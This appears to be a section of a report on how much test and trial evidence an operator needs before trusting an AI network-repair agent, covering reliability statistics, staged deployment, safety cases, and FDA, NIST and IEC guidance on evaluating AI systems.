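Suppose an operator builds 10,000 items from 100 faults, with 100 variations of each, and the results for variations of the same fault have a correlation of 0.5. The correction for related items that applied to the maintenance questions in DiagnosticIQ divides 10,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, so the set is equivalent to about 198 independent items. If a model made no errors on the set, the upper bound on its error rate would be roughly 1.5%, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 independent items would give.

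*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how the unit of counting affects an error bound. Its test of an automatic evaluator found no false positives on 20 physical components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives 54 cases and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The study bases its main conclusion on the 20 components and treats the lower figure as descriptive. An operator could likewise count separate faults, sites or software versions before counting items.

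### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Some software for aircraft and other critical systems has to meet far stricter limits than 1 failure in 10,000. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

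Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their requirement, while one that receives a single input a day would need 1.32 years.

A repair agent that handles 1,000 faults a day is much closer to the slow case, and its operator may accept a far higher failure rate than an airline would. If each simulated repair takes two minutes, 100 copies of the agent could finish 30,000 runs in ten hours. Judging the results could take much longer, as Butler and Finelli warn about tests in general. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each run would need 5,000 hours. The operator would also need 30,000 sufficiently different faults, which may be harder to find than the computing time.

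Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what an observer can expect next. Suppose a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer has no other reason to think it reliable or unreliable. In their model, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

After 30 clean days, there is a 50% chance that the next 30 days will also be clean. The chance of a clean year is 30/395, or about 8%. Stronger evidence from other sources would raise these figures, but an operator with only the test record has little reason to expect the clean run to continue for much more than another 30 days.

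Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a company's good track record and a long test without failures together give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. If the company's method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, they put the chance that the next will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again for an observer with no other information. After eight successes, this is 90%.

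Changes to a system weaken the evidence from earlier tests. A record of 30,000 clean trials is direct evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume the program is at least as reliable as before. The same concern applies to a new version of a language model or a change to its instructions.

Adding a second check, such as another model or an engineer who approves each plan, may not solve the problem. If the agent writes 50 wrong plans a day and the engineer catches 90% of them, five will get through. The engineer may catch fewer if both make mistakes on the same difficult faults. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which people wrote 27 versions of one program and researchers ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would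 have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An operator therefore can't get the combined failure rate by multiplying the agent's rate by the engineer's. The operator can test the two together by including known wrong plans among the ones the engineer reviews, preferably plans that the agent wrote.

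### Evidence from staged use

In shadow running, the agent receives live faults and writes plans, but engineers carry out their own repairs. An operator with 1,000 faults a day could collect 30,000 realistic cases in a month, although repeated faults would reduce the effective number. Engineers could review every case where the agent's plan differed from theirs. The method is safe, but it cannot show what the agent's plans would have done to the network or how the agent would deal with the consequences of its own earlier actions.

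A limited live trial can show those consequences. The operator might let the agent handle 2% of faults, restrict it to commands that an engineer can undo, and start with stations whose users have other coverage. If the agent handled 20 faults a day, the trial would reach 300 cases in 15 days, enough for a 95% chance of revealing a problem that occurs 1% of the time. Reaching 30,000 cases would take more than four years, so a trial of this size is good at finding common problems but not rare ones.

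Rollback, which restores the earlier settings, limits the harm only if someone notices the problem in time. The performance data in ZTE's records covers 15-minute periods, so a drop in service that triggers no alarm could last that long before it appears in the data. Rollback also cannot undo some harm, such as a failed emergency call.

ZTE's field test of its agents' changes resembled a live trial, but the team used the results to choose test items. The share of live changes that made service worse, together with the harm they did, would be more direct evidence of readiness than any score on the finished items, but Xiao and colleagues do not report that share.

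After release, the operator has to keep counting failures, near misses and cases where an engineer overruled the agent. It helps to decide in advance what would end the trial, for example one unauthorized reset or three failed repairs of the same type. Without such a rule, people who have invested in the system may excuse each incident.

A safety case brings this evidence together in a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the "super cell" alarm, the claim might be that the agent may clear IQ fragments without approval on stations running a specified software version, but needs an engineer's approval before resetting a board. The case would then present the evidence for each part of the claim and any evidence against it. A narrow claim like this is much easier to support than "the agent is ready for autonomous network maintenance".

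A safety case can still be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that costly analyses supporting very low accident rates often turn out to be mistaken, and not necessarily through bad faith. An operator should therefore have someone outside the project look for flaws in the case. The operator should also treat early incidents as possible evidence against the case, even when the predicted failure rate is very low.

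### What official bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to consider what evidence it should require for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so manufacturers do not have to follow it.

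The FDA's announcement describes an approach loosely modeled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first be benchmarked outside the clinic, then undergo clinical confirmation to test whether it works as intended before it reaches patients. Monitoring after release would depend on the level of risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether agents need additional evaluation or oversight, because they act in several steps, use external tools and give people fewer chances to review their actions.

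According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge that risk by how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Devices for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able than clinicians to recognize a mistake. This fits the study in which members of the public did much worse with language models than the models did alone.

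The FDA also doubts that testing a representative sample of inputs will always be possible, because generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). In 2025, the agency noted that static benchmarks can provide a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions (Medical Device Network, 2025).

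Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) concludes that the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for devices that use generative AI, though applying the existing standard may be difficult. There is little precedent. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counted about 1,450 authorized devices that use AI and found none that appeared to use generative AI.

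IEC 61508 is the main international safety standard for electronic equipment in industrial control systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the standard highly recommends testing with statistically chosen inputs for software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. A plant operator therefore can't rely on test results alone for the plant's most critical functions.

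The US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators has a pass mark of 80%, but Hwang and colleagues put the margin of error for a 50-question exam at about 11 percentage points either way. A candidate who would get 75% of such questions right in the long run would pass about a quarter of the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can tolerate this because candidates must also pass other tests. A company that applies the 80% mark to a model without those other tests is using only part of the commission's standard.

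General guidance on AI evaluation covers how to run tests more than how to decide whether a system is ready. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as the aims. NIST has also published statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated them on 22 language models.

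NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of its best-practice guide to running benchmarks. The guide also leaves out tests of agents, which NAAIMES says raise further questions about reliability and about the software around the model. These limits are reasonable for such a guide, but they exclude much of what a network operator would need to know about a repair agent.

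NIST's August 2026 draft comes closer to meeting that need. It gives organizations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives, including assessments of agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An operator could use the method to organize the kinds of evidence in the table at the start of this section, but would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

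### What scores are good for

A test of a few hundred items can be enough to reject a system, although it can't prove that one is safe. Suppose an operator requires fewer than 1 dangerous mistake in 10,000 items, and a model makes one on a 223-item test. A model that just met the requirement would have only about a 2% chance of making any dangerous mistake on that test. If engineers confirm that the answer key is right and the mistake is dangerous, the operator has good reason to reject the model. Rejecting weak systems this way also means fewer of them reach a live trial, where their mistakes could do harm.

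Kaur's calculations show the same imbalance. With 520 items and failure rates around 1 in 10,000, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. For failures that occur around 1% of the time, a clean result provides more evidence than a failure, so an operator can learn a lot from a clean test on common mistakes.

Scores for separate steps also help developers decide what to fix. In the power-grid test, a language model called Command-R checked 13.1% of the worst pairs on average, but its final reports included only 1.9%. It submitted a report in only about one run in eight. A score for the final report alone would have made its search look worse than it was. A developer who saw both figures might start by making sure the model submits its findings.

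Evaluation sets are particularly useful for comparing versions of the same system. Suppose a new version gets 30 of 446 items right that the old version got wrong, and gets 12 wrong that the old version got right, so its score rises by 4 points. If two models scoring near 30% had answered separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, too large to support a conclusion. But Hwang and colleagues point out that when models answer the same items, the uncertainty depends on the items where their results differ. Here the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

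Engineers should still read the 12 items that the new version got wrong. If one of them involves resetting a working station, the old version may be the safer choice despite its lower score.

These comparisons become less useful as models' scores get closer together. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 could no longer distinguish well between the leading models. An operator will need to add harder items as models improve, but the older items are worth keeping to check that a new version can still do the routine work.
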